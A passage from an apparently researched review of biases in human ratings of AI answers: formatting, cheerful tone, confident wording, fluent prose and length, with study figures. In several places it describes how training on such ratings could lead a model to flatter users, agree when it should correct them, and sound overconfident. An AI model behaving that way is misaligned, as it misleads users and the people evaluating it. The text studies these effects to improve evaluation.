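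Zhang and colleagues isolated the effect of formatting by taking answers that contained a feature and removing only that feature. They made 200 pairs for each feature. An unbiased judge should pick each version about half the time, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time, the version with emojis 86.8% and the version with a list 75.8%. It also chose the version with a link 87.3% of the time, but that result is harder to interpret because a link may be useful.

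This test changes the formatting of text much as the beauty filter changes the attractiveness of faces, but all the judges were AI models. It shows that a judge can reward formatting for its own sake, but not how much of the human preference would remain with the content held fixed. Six other models in the same test chose bold text between 37.5% and 99.3% of the time, so not every AI judge strongly prefers formatting.

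Even a moderate human preference matters for training, because adding bold text is much easier for a model than improving its content. Zhang and colleagues also found that a reward model could become strongly biased toward a format when biased pairs made up less than 1% of its training data.

### Equal agreement but unequal preference

*Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (Smith, Chilton and Bragg, 2026) shows that people can rate two sources of comments on writing about equally on specific points and still prefer one of them. The researchers asked disabled people to mark phrases reflecting prejudice against disabled people in short stories, explain the problem and suggest a correction. They combined these responses into one set of annotations for each story and had GPT-4o produce another. Just over 100 other disabled participants then assessed both sets, believing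 both came from AI.

Participants agreed with the AI's and the human annotations about equally when judging them sentence by sentence, at an average of 72.3%. But when they chose an overall favorite, 43.9% picked the AI's annotations, 23.4% picked the human ones, and 32.7% had no preference. Of those who had a preference, 65% favored the AI's. Participants praised the AI's consistency and accessible style.

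The AI wrote in a neutral, cautious tone and organized its overall comments on each story into bullet points, with labels for the problem and the alternative. The human set was more direct and used essay-like prose for the overall comments. Smith and colleagues conclude that people judge annotations on more than correctness, and that small choices of style may affect how credible the annotations seem.

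This is not a clear demonstration of a halo effect. If a pleasant style had influenced every judgement, agreement with the AI's individual comments should have risen too, and it did not. Style appears to have affected the participants' overall choice but not their specific ratings. That would be reassuring for a project that collects specific ratings, but most preference data records only the overall choice.

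The study is also limited as evidence about style because it measured agreement instead of accuracy, on a subject where disabled people themselves often disagree, and did not vary style separately from content. The human set combined many people's comments in summaries that GPT-4o drafted and the researchers edited, so it may have seemed less coherent for reasons other than its layout. Repeating the vote with the human comments in the AI's layout would show how much of the preference came from presentation.

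### Cheerful answers

Tone can also sway votes. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published in April 2025 by Chen, Chiang and colleagues from the team behind Chatbot Arena, analyzes this effect. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and calculated how often each tone beat the others.

| Tone of the answer | Wins against neutral | Wins against negative |
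|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 63.7% | 78.3% |
| Positive | 58.6% | 70.7% |
| Neutral | – | 63.9% |
| Very negative | 54.0% | 64.8% |

Moving from a negative to a neutral tone adds 0.57 in log-odds, moving from neutral to positive adds 0.35, and moving from positive to very positive adds only 0.20. Extra cheerfulness seems to help less and less, much as the beauty filter did less for faces that were already attractive, although the five tones may not be equally far apart.

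Very negative answers are an exception to this pattern, doing better than both neutral and negative ones. Chen, Chiang and colleagues suggest that this reflects requests such as "Roast me", where the user wants an insult. A fixed penalty for negative tone would therefore lower the scores of some answers that did what the user asked.

The win rates don't show that tone caused the votes, as Chen, Chiang and colleagues acknowledge. Better models may also be more cheerful, and an answer that refuses a reasonable request may sound dismissive as well as unhelpful. When their regression controlled for other features, a positive tone still helped, but much less than length did, and emojis made almost no difference.

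Arena's voters also choose the answer they prefer overall, and someone learning to cook, for example, may reasonably enjoy encouragement.

### Agreement and flattery

The instructions for labelling tone count "mildly critical" answers as negative. An answer that correctly points out a flaw in a user's business plan could therefore be labelled negative, and a rater who dislikes criticism might vote against it. Training on such votes would teach a model to agree with people when it should correct them.

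*CompanionSim* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, offers some indirect evidence. US participants rated synthetic conversations in which the chatbot's behavior varied. When the chatbot invalidated the user, participants found it less likable and had less emotional and cognitive trust in it (cognitive trust is confidence in a system's competence and reliability). Reminders that the chatbot was an AI also lowered likability and cognitive trust, even though they are true. A model trained on ratings like these could learn to avoid honest statements that users find unwelcome.

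Participants who used AI frequently also gave higher ratings on all four scales, and the difference was largest for cognitive trust. A project that recruits mainly heavy users may therefore get higher ratings for a chatbot than its eventual audience would give. If heavy users rate every chatbot higher by the same amount, this will raise scores on a scale but won't change comparisons between two answers.

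*CompanionSim* measured trust in a chatbot, not the perceived quality of a particular answer. Researchers could fairly easily test the effect of praise directly by asking raters to judge the accuracy of the same answer with and without an opening such as "What a thoughtful question". Any increase in accuracy ratings when the praise is included would be illusory halo.

Agreement is harder to isolate because it changes what the answer claims. An answer that agrees with the user is wrong if the user says the capital of Australia is Sydney, but right if the user says it is Canberra. A fair test needs both kinds of case, because raters who are rewarding accuracy will favor agreement only when the user is right. Raters who also favor it when the user is wrong are substituting agreement for accuracy.

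## Confident wording

Confident wording, unlike bold text or a cheerful greeting, is part of what an answer claims. A rater who has confirmed the date can reasonably prefer "The bridge opened in 1932" to "The bridge probably opened in 1932". The bias arises when a rater believes the date is right because the wording is confident.

### The confidence heuristic

People assume that a more confident speaker knows more and is right more often, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, tested it in three experiments with college students. The students evaluated two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. They tended to prefer the overconfident adviser to the one whose estimates were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that they matched how often the stocks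 rose.

An adviser's confidence also affected how knowledgeable the students thought the adviser was. In the third experiment, it even affected how many correct predictions they believed the adviser had made. This is close to a halo effect, because the students' impression of an adviser's manner changed their judgement of the adviser's record.

Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy is often sensible. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, note that the two frequently go together, though the link can be weak or absent. With AI answers, this shortcut works only to the extent that the model's wording is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong.

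### What happens when people see the errors

Confidence can reduce credibility once people notice a mistake. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes a study in which the psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and three colleagues had 48 students read versions of a courtroom transcript. When the key witness made no visible error, students found the confident version more credible than the uncertain one. When the witness got the time of a theft wrong by an hour and a half, they found the uncertain version more credible.

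A second experiment, with 103 participants, used two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. Participants at first believed the confident witness. After learning that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day, they found the unconfident one more credible. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues concluded in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) that people judge whether a source's confidence matches its accuracy. In later work, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney argued that people treat confidence as a valid cue only until they have evidence about whether it matches accuracy.

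Raters often get no such evidence. Sah and colleagues tested what happens without it by asking 377 people to estimate strangers' weights from five photographs. Each participant had a fictional adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either always right or always wrong.

Participants who learned after each photograph whether the adviser had been right gave the confident but wrong adviser a lower average credibility rating than the unsure but wrong one (2.39 versus 2.98). Among participants who got no feedback, the adviser's accuracy made no difference to the ratings. They rated confident advisers higher than unsure ones (3.54 versus 3.20, a d of about 0.5). They also moved their own estimates 93% of the way towards a confident adviser's figure, compared with 60% for an unsure adviser's.

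A third group could get feedback by giving up a ticket in the prize lottery. People with an unsure adviser did this 1.58 times out of five on average, compared with 0.63 times for people with a confident one. This may matter even more for rating projects than the difference in credibility, because checking a claim takes a rater time. If raters check assertive answers less often, errors in those answers are the most likely to go unnoticed.

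*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found that people need feedback to judge AI advisers too. Participants answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. When they saw the correct answer after each conversation, a consistently accurate assistant persuaded them 67% of the time and a consistently wrong one 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, which did not differ reliably. The experiments show that people are poor at detecting bad advice unaided, but they did not vary how confident the assistant sounded, so they can't show how much tone contributes.

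Feedback may not work against every kind of confidence. In a 2018 Harvard Business Review article, *When overconfidence is an asset, and when it's a liability*, Nathan Meikle reported that candidates who showed overconfidence nonverbally remained the most trusted even after their overconfidence was exposed. An authoritative style might have a similar effect in written answers, since it conveys confidence without stating a level of certainty that could later prove wrong.

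### The assertiveness experiment

The most direct test on AI answers is *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), in which five language models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions and answered how-to questions. Hidden instructions varied the style of the answers. One was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if very knowledgeable. Another was to be cautious, defensive and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar. Two more were to use simple or complex language, and a baseline version had no style instruction.

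This produced 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers scored each answer's overall quality from 1 to 5, and a second group checked each answer for particular kinds of error. A third group rated how assertive and how complex the answers were, which confirmed that the instructions had worked. Each worker did only one of these jobs, so nobody's quality score could influence their own error marks in the main comparison.

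A hidden instruction might change the real number of errors as well as the tone, so Hosking and colleagues carefully checked 300 examples for each error type themselves to estimate the real rates. The table shows the percentage of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

| Hidden instruction | Errors reported by crowdworkers | Errors found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
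| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers underreported errors in every style, by about 5 points for cautious answers and 22 for assertive ones. They also got the order backwards, judging cautious answers the least accurate when the researchers found them the most accurate. Cautious answers were more accurate partly because they tended to be shorter and made fewer claims. The pattern was the same for inconsistencies with the prompt, which crowdworkers reported in 2.6% of assertive answers and the researchers found in 19.3%.

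The workers were told to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google, so confident wording should have affected their error marks less than a quick overall vote. Evidently, other qualities of a response can still affect raters' answers to a separate question about accuracy.

The researchers' own figures are imprecise. Their percentages imply between 48 and 60 checked answers per style, with 14 errors among 57 assertive answers and 6 among 48 cautious ones, a difference that could be due to chance. But crowdworkers reported more than three times as many errors in cautious answers as in assertive ones, which would be evidence of bias even if the two styles had the same real error rate.

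The researchers also knew what they were testing and acknowledge that their checks were not strictly unbiased. Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, adds that the researchers were human too, but checked carefully because they had a stake in the study. If assertive wording fooled them as well, the true shortfall for assertive answers would be even larger.

### Assertiveness and overall quality

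Ratings of assertiveness correlated strongly with overall quality scores (0.68), but this alone does not show that assertive wording raised the scores. Quality could instead have raised the assertiveness ratings, since a complete and well-organized answer may seem more assertive. This is more likely because the third group rated how "assertive and persuasive" each answer was, and good answers are often persuasive on their merits.

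A model's knowledge of the subject could also affect both ratings, since more knowledge allows a better answer with less need to hedge. Refusals might also lower both ratings, since a refusal is unassertive and unhelpful, and the cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%.

The hidden instructions are better evidence of causation because the researchers chose the tone. Assertive instructions led to slightly higher quality scores than no instruction, and cautious instructions led to the lowest scores. But the instructions also changed the content. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model given the cautious instruction said it didn't know much about sloe gin and described how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater would be right to mark that down, however it was worded. So the experiment is stronger evidence that assertiveness hides errors than that it raises overall scores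 by any particular amount.

Hosking and colleagues also found that Llama 2, which Meta trained by reinforcement learning on human preferences, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same level of rated quality. They call this preliminary evidence that such training raises assertiveness faster than quality. The two models differed in many ways besides training, but the comparison shows that a model can score as highly with a less assertive tone.

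### Complex language

Hosking and colleagues expected complex language to hide errors too, because technical vocabulary can suggest expertise, but it did not do so for factual errors. Crowdworkers reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers (5.1% and 4.4%), while the researchers found somewhat fewer in the complex ones. The shortfall in crowdworkers' reports was therefore smaller for complex language, at 14 points compared with 20 for simple language.

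Complexity correlated with quality scores at 0.53. Assertiveness may explain some of this, since people tended to rate simply worded answers as less assertive. Complexity also seems to have hidden repetition. The researchers found it in 15.2% of complex answers and crowdworkers reported it in 3.2%, whereas the two groups nearly agreed about simple answers. A project trying to catch factual errors should still worry more about tone than vocabulary.

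### Confidence labels and hedges in newer experiments

In most of the more recent experiments, signs of confidence raised perceived accuracy, though none of those described here repeats the 2023 design with current models. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed each of 5,151 people one chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. Most participants also saw a sign of high or low confidence, which was a label, a percentage or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree on this approach". The researchers assigned these signs regardless of whether the answer was right.

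People rated the accuracy of answers arbitrarily labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those labeled low-confidence at 3.62. The difference is small (d of about 0.17), but it is as large as the difference between correct answers, which averaged 3.77, and incorrect ones, which averaged 3.62.

After participants learned whether the answer was correct, their trust fell by an average of 0.57 points if they had seen a high-confidence sign and 0.41 points if they had seen a low-confidence one. This resembles the courtroom result. In a rating project, raters give their scores at the earlier stage, before anyone has told them whether the answer is correct.

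Believing a confidence label is reasonable, because a well-designed system would show high confidence mainly when it was right. Hedges that carry real information also help people judge an AI's work. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants used an AI's messages to judge whether it had placed a puzzle piece correctly. Average perceived correctness was 77.6 out of 100 with generic messages and 56.1 when the researchers used the true outcomes to decide where to put hedges. Participants who saw these hedges also became better at telling right placements from wrong ones. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, which was a weak guide to its errors, did not produce a similar improvement.

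When hedges are informative, then, a hedged answer partly deserves its lower rating.

### Whether raters penalize justified hedging

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 599 people rate true answers, false answers and refusals, using text from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People rated the false answers about 0.8 points less accurate than the true ones on a five-point scale. Yet they were roughly 1.6 points more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, based on the reported differences, even though a refusal is sometimes the most honest response.

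When two of the 18 responses were refusals, adding a reason such as "as I found conflicting information" raised satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91, but when four were refusals, a reason made no significant difference. Refusing also didn't make a system's other answers seem more accurate to participants. These results fit Hosking and colleagues' earlier finding that refusing a reasonable request lowered overall scores more than any other error, and much more than factual errors did.

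A refusal is an extreme case, because it gives the reader nothing to use. Milder admissions of uncertainty may help. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured how strongly different traits were associated with being preferred in three sets of human votes. More confident statements scored 0.22 in MultiPref, 0.43 in a set of arena votes and 0.44 in PRISM. Acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored 0.14, 0.27 and 0.36. Both traits can be associated with winning because an answer can state its main points firmly and still acknowledge its limits. The associations may not be causal, since better answers may simply do both more often.

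Even perfectly informed raters can teach a model to hedge too little. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on some kind of question. A standard way to score stated confidence is a penalty of

$$(p-x)^2$$

where p is the stated probability of being right, and x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better.

| Wording | Penalty if right | Penalty if wrong | Average penalty |
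|---|---|---|---|
| "Certainly" (p = 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.40 |
| "I'm 60% sure" (p = 0.6) | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The hedged wording is better on average. But a rater who knew the truth and compared both versions of each answer would choose "certainly" whenever the answer was right, which is 60% of the time. A preference pair records only which version won, so it leaves out the much greater harm of being confidently wrong. If the reward model can't tell which answers are right, it learns a preference of 0.41 in log-odds for "certainly". Fitting that preference exactly with DPO at β = 0.1 would multiply the model's odds of choosing the confident wording by about 58.

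Raters swayed by confident wording would add to this. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models are commonly biased against expressions of uncertainty, but that finding doesn't show how much of the bias comes from the raters.

### Which people are most affected

The evidence on personality is mixed. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, found that reflective thinkers regard moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation is fairly certain. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who enjoy effortful thinking were best able to resist persuasion. But Price and Stone found that such people leaned more towards the overconfident adviser. Recruiting thoughtful raters may help, but these results are too inconsistent for a project to rely on it.

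Nahar and colleagues measured a different trait, the desire for definite answers. People with more of this desire distinguished less sharply between true and false answers. The gap in their perceived accuracy ratings was 0.72 points, compared with 0.93 for people with less of it.

People's reliance on confident wording also varies by language. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual people hard geography questions with only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". Participants then chose whether to rely on the AI or look up the answer. They never saw the AI's answer, so only the wording could affect their choice. They relied on strongly worded openings 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

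Speakers hedge more routinely in Japanese than in English, and participants were also more willing to rely on hedged openings in Japanese. A correction for hedging estimated from English ratings could therefore be wrong for Japanese ones. Rathi and colleagues also note that people rely on plain statements, such as "The answer is...", even more than on emphatic ones, so deleting emphatic words would not make answers neutral.

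## Length and fluent prose

An answer that reads smoothly can seem right even without confident wording. Psychologists call the ease of taking in information "processing fluency", and their experiments show that people partly mistake it for truth, intelligence or learning. Extra words make an answer slower to read, so the appeal of longer answers probably comes from an impression of thoroughness rather than from fluency.

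### Ease of reading and judgements of truth

Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background. Some were in easy-to-read colors such as blue, and others in harder-to-read colors such as yellow. The students judged the harder-to-read statements true at about chance level, and the easier-to-read ones more often. Color has no bearing on whether a statement is true, so the most likely explanation is ease of reading. The effect was small (d of about 0.13).

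Repetition has a larger effect. People rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated the effect at 0.37, on a scale almost identical to d. This estimate is corrected for small studies with weak results that appear to be missing from the literature. The effect varied widely in size between studies, but earlier work cited in the review found it even when people knew the relevant facts or had an incentive to be accurate.

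The usual explanation is that a repeated statement is easier to process, and people take this ease as a sign of truth. But repetition may also strengthen the links between ideas in memory, so 0.37 isn't a pure measure of fluency.

Two AI answers to the same prompt often share a claim, so a rater who reads both sees it twice. A long answer may also repeat its opening conclusion in a closing summary. Either kind of repetition could make the claim seem truer, although this is an extrapolation from experiments on single statements.

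Taking ease of reading as a sign of truth is often reasonable. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one. But people notice the feeling of ease more readily than its cause, so they give a claim the same credit whether the ease comes from good reasoning or from text in a readable color.

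People can unlearn the shortcut, at least in the laboratory. *Reversing the Truth Effect* describes experiments with a learning phase in which statements that were easy to process tended to be false. Afterwards, participants judged such statements less true. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found this reversal harder to produce with repetition than with color contrast. Telling raters which polished answers were wrong might therefore weaken the shortcut, but less so for claims they have read many times.

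### Long words and judgements of intelligence

Many writers expect difficult prose to impress readers. Oppenheimer (2006) polled 110 Stanford undergraduates for *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, and 86% admitted using complicated language to make an essay sound more valid or intelligent. He then tested whether this works.

In the first of five experiments, he took excerpts from applications to graduate school and replaced every noun, verb and adjective with the longest suitable synonym in a thesaurus. Readers decided whether to admit the applicant and rated their confidence, which gave a score from −7 to 7. The original excerpts averaged 0.67 and the altered ones −2.1. Automatic replacement can produce clumsy sentences, so this result alone doesn't show that the difficulty of the text lowered the scores. The other experiments varied the difficulty in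 other ways and asked readers to rate the author's intelligence out of 7.

| Text | Easier version | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| Descartes, named as the author, in a simpler or more complex translation | 6.5 | 5.6 |
| The same translations without his name | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| Sociology abstract, with its long words shortened or left alone | 4.80 | 4.26 |
| Application essay in a plain or ornate font | 4.50 | 4.04 |
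| Application essay in normal or faint print | 4.0 | 5.0 |

In the sociology abstract, automatic replacement instead made the text simpler and its author seemed more intelligent (d of 0.44), which answers the objection about clumsy replacements. The font experiment isolates fluency best because the words were identical. The instructions used the same font as the text so that readers would not blame the applicant for it, but the ornate font still lowered the applicant's rated intelligence (d of 0.48).

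Each of these results is statistically weak. The statistics Oppenheimer reports for the first four experiments give two-sided p-values between about 0.05 and 0.10, so differences at least this large would appear about 5 to 10% of the time even if difficulty had no effect. The four results are more convincing together than separately because they are all in the same direction.

The faint print, from a printer low on toner, raised the author's rated intelligence by a full point. Oppenheimer argues that readers could see why the page was hard to read, tried to allow for it and overcorrected. Only 27 students took part, but the result suggests that if a rating project warns its raters about polished prose, some may start marking it down.

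These findings seem to conflict with the experiment by Hosking and colleagues, in which more complex AI answers tended to receive higher quality scores, possibly because the long words Oppenheimer tested were needless, while a complex AI answer may contain more information. Oppenheimer also notes that a long word is sometimes the most precise one, and that experts may read jargon more easily than newcomers do.

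### Fluent lecturers

BPS Research Digest's *Engaging lecturers can breed overconfidence* (2013) describes an experiment on fluent speech, in which students watched a science lecture on video. Smooth delivery raised their estimates of how much they had learned, but not how much they actually learned. The digest cautions that the lecture was brief, and that a fumbling lecturer might do more harm in a real course, where students can daydream or skip class.

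Later experiments tested some of these doubts. Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues had the same instructor give a 22-minute lecture in either a strong, confident manner or a less fluent one (*The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors*). Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues again found a gap between how much students thought they had learned and how much they had (*Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*). Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found the gap in online teaching, where fluency also affected students' evaluations of the instructor.

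The evidence is mixed. *Lecturer fluency can impact students' judgments of learning and actual learning performance* (Wilford, Kurpad and colleagues, 2020) suggests that fluent delivery can sometimes help students learn. A clear AI explanation may likewise teach better than a muddled one. But a rater's feeling of having understood an answer is unreliable evidence that they did. A project could instead ask the rater a question that only someone who understood the answer could get right.

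### Essay marking

Teachers and examiners were judging prose long before anyone rated AI answers. *Is a Long Essay Always a Good Essay* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies of how length, spelling and handwriting affect the marks they give.

Spelling provides the clearest evidence of a halo. In one study, trainee teachers gave lower marks to essays with errors in spelling, grammar and punctuation, even though they had been told to grade only content. In another, good essays with more of these errors lost marks even on criteria that concerned only content. Handwriting and length also affected grades in a study of teachers' overall judgements, but an overall grade is harder to interpret because a school may want it to reflect presentation.

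Length correlates strongly with marks. Most studies in one review found correlations between 0.50 and 0.70, which means that length can predict 25 to 49% of the variation in marks (the square of the correlation). In the essay section of the SAT, a US college admissions test, word count accounted for 39% of the variation.

The association may partly reflect true halo, since it takes some space to develop an argument. A study of primary-school writing supports this interpretation. Length correlated at 0.62 with both the overall mark and the mark for content, but at only 0.09 with the mark for grammar and spelling. If long essays had made a good general impression, all the marks should have risen together, like the even ratings that Thorndike found among army officers. The uneven pattern counts against a general halo, but it doesn't rule out a narrower one in which markers assume that a long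 essay has good content.

Fleckenstein and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities with essays that students in Germany and Switzerland had written in English. Length still predicted professional raters' scores after they controlled for the students' English grades, reading and listening skills, and other characteristics. This suggests a bias, but the longer essays may also have been better than those characteristics would predict.

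The researchers then had 84 trainee teachers mark a selection of the essays in which length had no relation to the professional scores. The trainees tended to give length less credit than the professionals had. The experiment can't show which group was biased, because it uses the professional scores as its standard. The trainees may have undervalued length, as the researchers conclude. Or the professionals may have overvalued it, in which case the long essays in this selection were worse than the short ones with the same scores, and the trainees were right to mark them lower.

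Experience doesn't seem to remove the association. In two earlier studies that compared experienced and novice raters, the correlation between length and marks was slightly stronger for the experienced ones.

Length is probably a better sign of ability in a timed exam than in an AI answer. A student who writes 400 words of English in half an hour has shown some command of the language. A language model can write 400 words about as easily as 100, so a rater can infer little from length about what the model knows.

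### Longer explanations and confidence in AI answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether longer explanations make people more confident in an AI's answer. The model chose each answer before being asked to explain it at different lengths, so the explanation couldn't change whether the answer was right.

Of the study's 301 participants, 179 took part in the experiment on length. Each saw an AI's answers to 40 questions and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some saw exam-style multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2, older models from OpenAI and Google, and others saw trivia questions answered by a version of GPT-4o.

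The researchers tested nine kinds of explanation, combining three lengths with three levels of stated confidence. The median length was 64 to 115 words for long explanations and 24 to 34 for short ones, depending on the model. The barest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about 9 words. Each question appeared about equally often with each kind of explanation, so the easier questions were not concentrated in one group.

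Participants were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones, and least confident in answers with no explanation. Steyvers and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as Bayes factors. The data were 25 times more likely if long and short explanations affected confidence differently than if they didn't. For short explanations compared with none, the ratio was over 100. These ratios don't measure the size of the effect.

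The longer explanations didn't help participants tell right answers from wrong ones. Given a random correct answer and a random incorrect one, participants were more confident in the correct one an average of 57% of the time with bare answers and 54% with long explanations. Guessing would give 50%. The data favored no real difference between the two conditions by about four to one. The models' own internal confidence scored between 75% and 78% on the same measure.

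The extra words gave reasons for the answer. An expert might have used those reasons to find mistakes, but most of these participants had little specialized knowledge. With GPT-3.5's help, they answered 51% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, while the model alone answered 52% correctly. Across both models, when participants overruled the AI, they were right 33% of the time and the AI was right 39% of the time.

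The trivia participants were also told not to look anything up, so the result applies best to raters who judge unfamiliar subjects without checking. These raters may give a longer answer a higher accuracy score without being any better able to tell whether it is accurate.

### Factual errors, short answers and bad grammar

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) tested length against accuracy. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general questions in 12 ways, then checked the answers and edited them where necessary. Half the versions had about 100 words and half about 50. Some were correct, some contained factual errors, and others imitated the mistakes of someone learning English.

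The judges were 377 crowdworkers and 20 people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, whom Wu and Aji call experts. The judges chose the better of two answers or declared a tie. Wu and Aji turned these choices into Elo ratings, a chess system in which only the difference between two ratings matters. A 100-point lead means an expected 64% of the votes, counting each tie as half a vote.

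| Version | Crowd, 100 words | Crowd, 50 words | Experts, 100 words | Experts, 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 | 970 | 1162 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1002 | 1137 | 964 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 | 952 | 1024 | 873 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 | 937 | 892 | 832 |
| Spelling errors | 1041 | 941 | 1138 | 986 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 921 | 1108 | 855 |

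Crowdworkers gave the longer answers with several major errors a higher Elo rating (1025) than the correct short ones (970), which implies that the longer answers would win about 58% of the votes between the two. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its rating by 121 points, while adding about three major errors lowered it by only 66.

The experts strongly preferred correct short answers to longer ones with major errors, but they penalized short answers at least as much as the crowd did. Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its expert rating by 133 points, while adding major errors lowered it by 270. The main difference between the two groups was how heavily they penalized errors. Wu and Aji describe the experts as the least biased towards length, based on a separate count of their choices. The experts judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons, so their ratings are less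 certain.

Some of the major errors were easy to spot. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Crowdworkers who accepted advice like this may not have been reading closely, even though the interface made them wait 20 seconds before voting. But inattention alone would only have pushed all the ratings closer together. The crowd must also have had some preference for length to rank the wrong answers above the correct short ones.

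Wu and Aji also conclude that judges favor answers with factual errors over answers with bad grammar, but the evidence for this is weaker for human judges. The crowd's ratings were nearly tied, at 1025 for answers with major factual errors and 1015 for answers with grammatical errors. Experts preferred the answers with grammatical errors by 216 points. The conclusion fits GPT-4 better, which rated the answers with major factual errors 90 points higher.

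The longer correct answers may have deserved to rank above the short correct ones, but ranking wrong answers above short correct ones is harder to defend. Asking crowdworkers to score accuracy separately did not solve the problem, as a later section explains.

### Models that imitated ChatGPT

In 2023, some developers tried to build cheap competitors to ChatGPT by training smaller models on its answers. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) reports that crowdworkers and GPT-4 often judged the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But adding more imitation data barely improved scores on various benchmarks and sometimes lowered them, while starting from a stronger base model raised them steadily.

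The raters were partly right, since the imitation models stayed on task much better than their base models. Copying ChatGPT's answers had taught them to respond in a helpful form but hadn't given them ChatGPT's abilities. A developer who relied only on the crowd's ratings could have concluded that the imitation models had caught up with ChatGPT.

This was a problem with 2023 models, and it doesn't show that today's smaller models lack substance. But if one model is trained on another's polished answers, raters may still find the two equally good on easy prompts, even when one has much less knowledge.

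### Clearer prose and trust

A test for a halo effect has to check whether raters also find the clearer version of a text more trustworthy. A higher clarity score alone is no evidence of bias, because the rewrite may really be clearer. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication*, measured both clarity and trustworthiness in a pilot study. They took passages from research papers written before ChatGPT's release and had GPT-3.5 improve them, using prompts such as "Please polish the following text". Twenty researchers in language technology then compared 200 pairs of original and rewritten passages, with two people judging each pair.

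| Quality | Preference for the rewritten text (d) |
|---|---|
| Clarity | 0.38 |
| Excitement | 0.26 |
| Authenticity | 0.12 |
| Trustworthiness | 0.10 |

The preference on trustworthiness was about a quarter as large as the preference on clarity, and it narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054). This is reassuring for projects that use expert raters and ask about trust separately. Some of the carry-over may also come from the study's definition of a trustworthy text as one that presents its arguments "clearly, reliably, and credibly", since raters who followed it had to count clarity towards trust.

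However, a small average could hide a halo that something else offset. Miletić and Falk note that language models often remove references when improving a passage, which gives careful readers good reason to trust the new version less. The raters also disagreed about trustworthiness and authenticity. Some clearly favored the human originals, while others strongly preferred the rewrites. To isolate the halo, researchers would need rewrites that keep every claim and reference.

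The GPT-3.5 rewrites help explain why long words don't always hurt a text. They used longer and more complex words than the originals, yet readers found them clearer. Oppenheimer's experiments changed only the vocabulary, while a language model can also make the sentences smoother.

### When length signals quality

Length influenced raters' judgments in both the MultiPref and PRISM datasets. To find out how much of that influence is justified, a project can list the points an answer needs to cover and check whether longer answers cover more of them.

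*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) evaluated deep research systems, which search the web and write long reports. Experts wrote 2,593 criteria for 101 requests. Some covered things the user had not mentioned but would need, such as the side effects of a medical treatment. Others took points away for errors, irrelevance or wordiness. AI judges then checked each report against the criteria for its request.

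Longer reports from Google's and OpenAI's systems tended to score higher, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Perplexity's system wrote the shortest reports and had the lowest overall score, 57%, compared with 68% for Google's and 66% for OpenAI's. The correlations between length and score are much lower than the 0.50 to 0.70 common in essay marking. Specific criteria may reduce the influence of a general impression of thoroughness, but reports and essays differ too much for a firm comparison.

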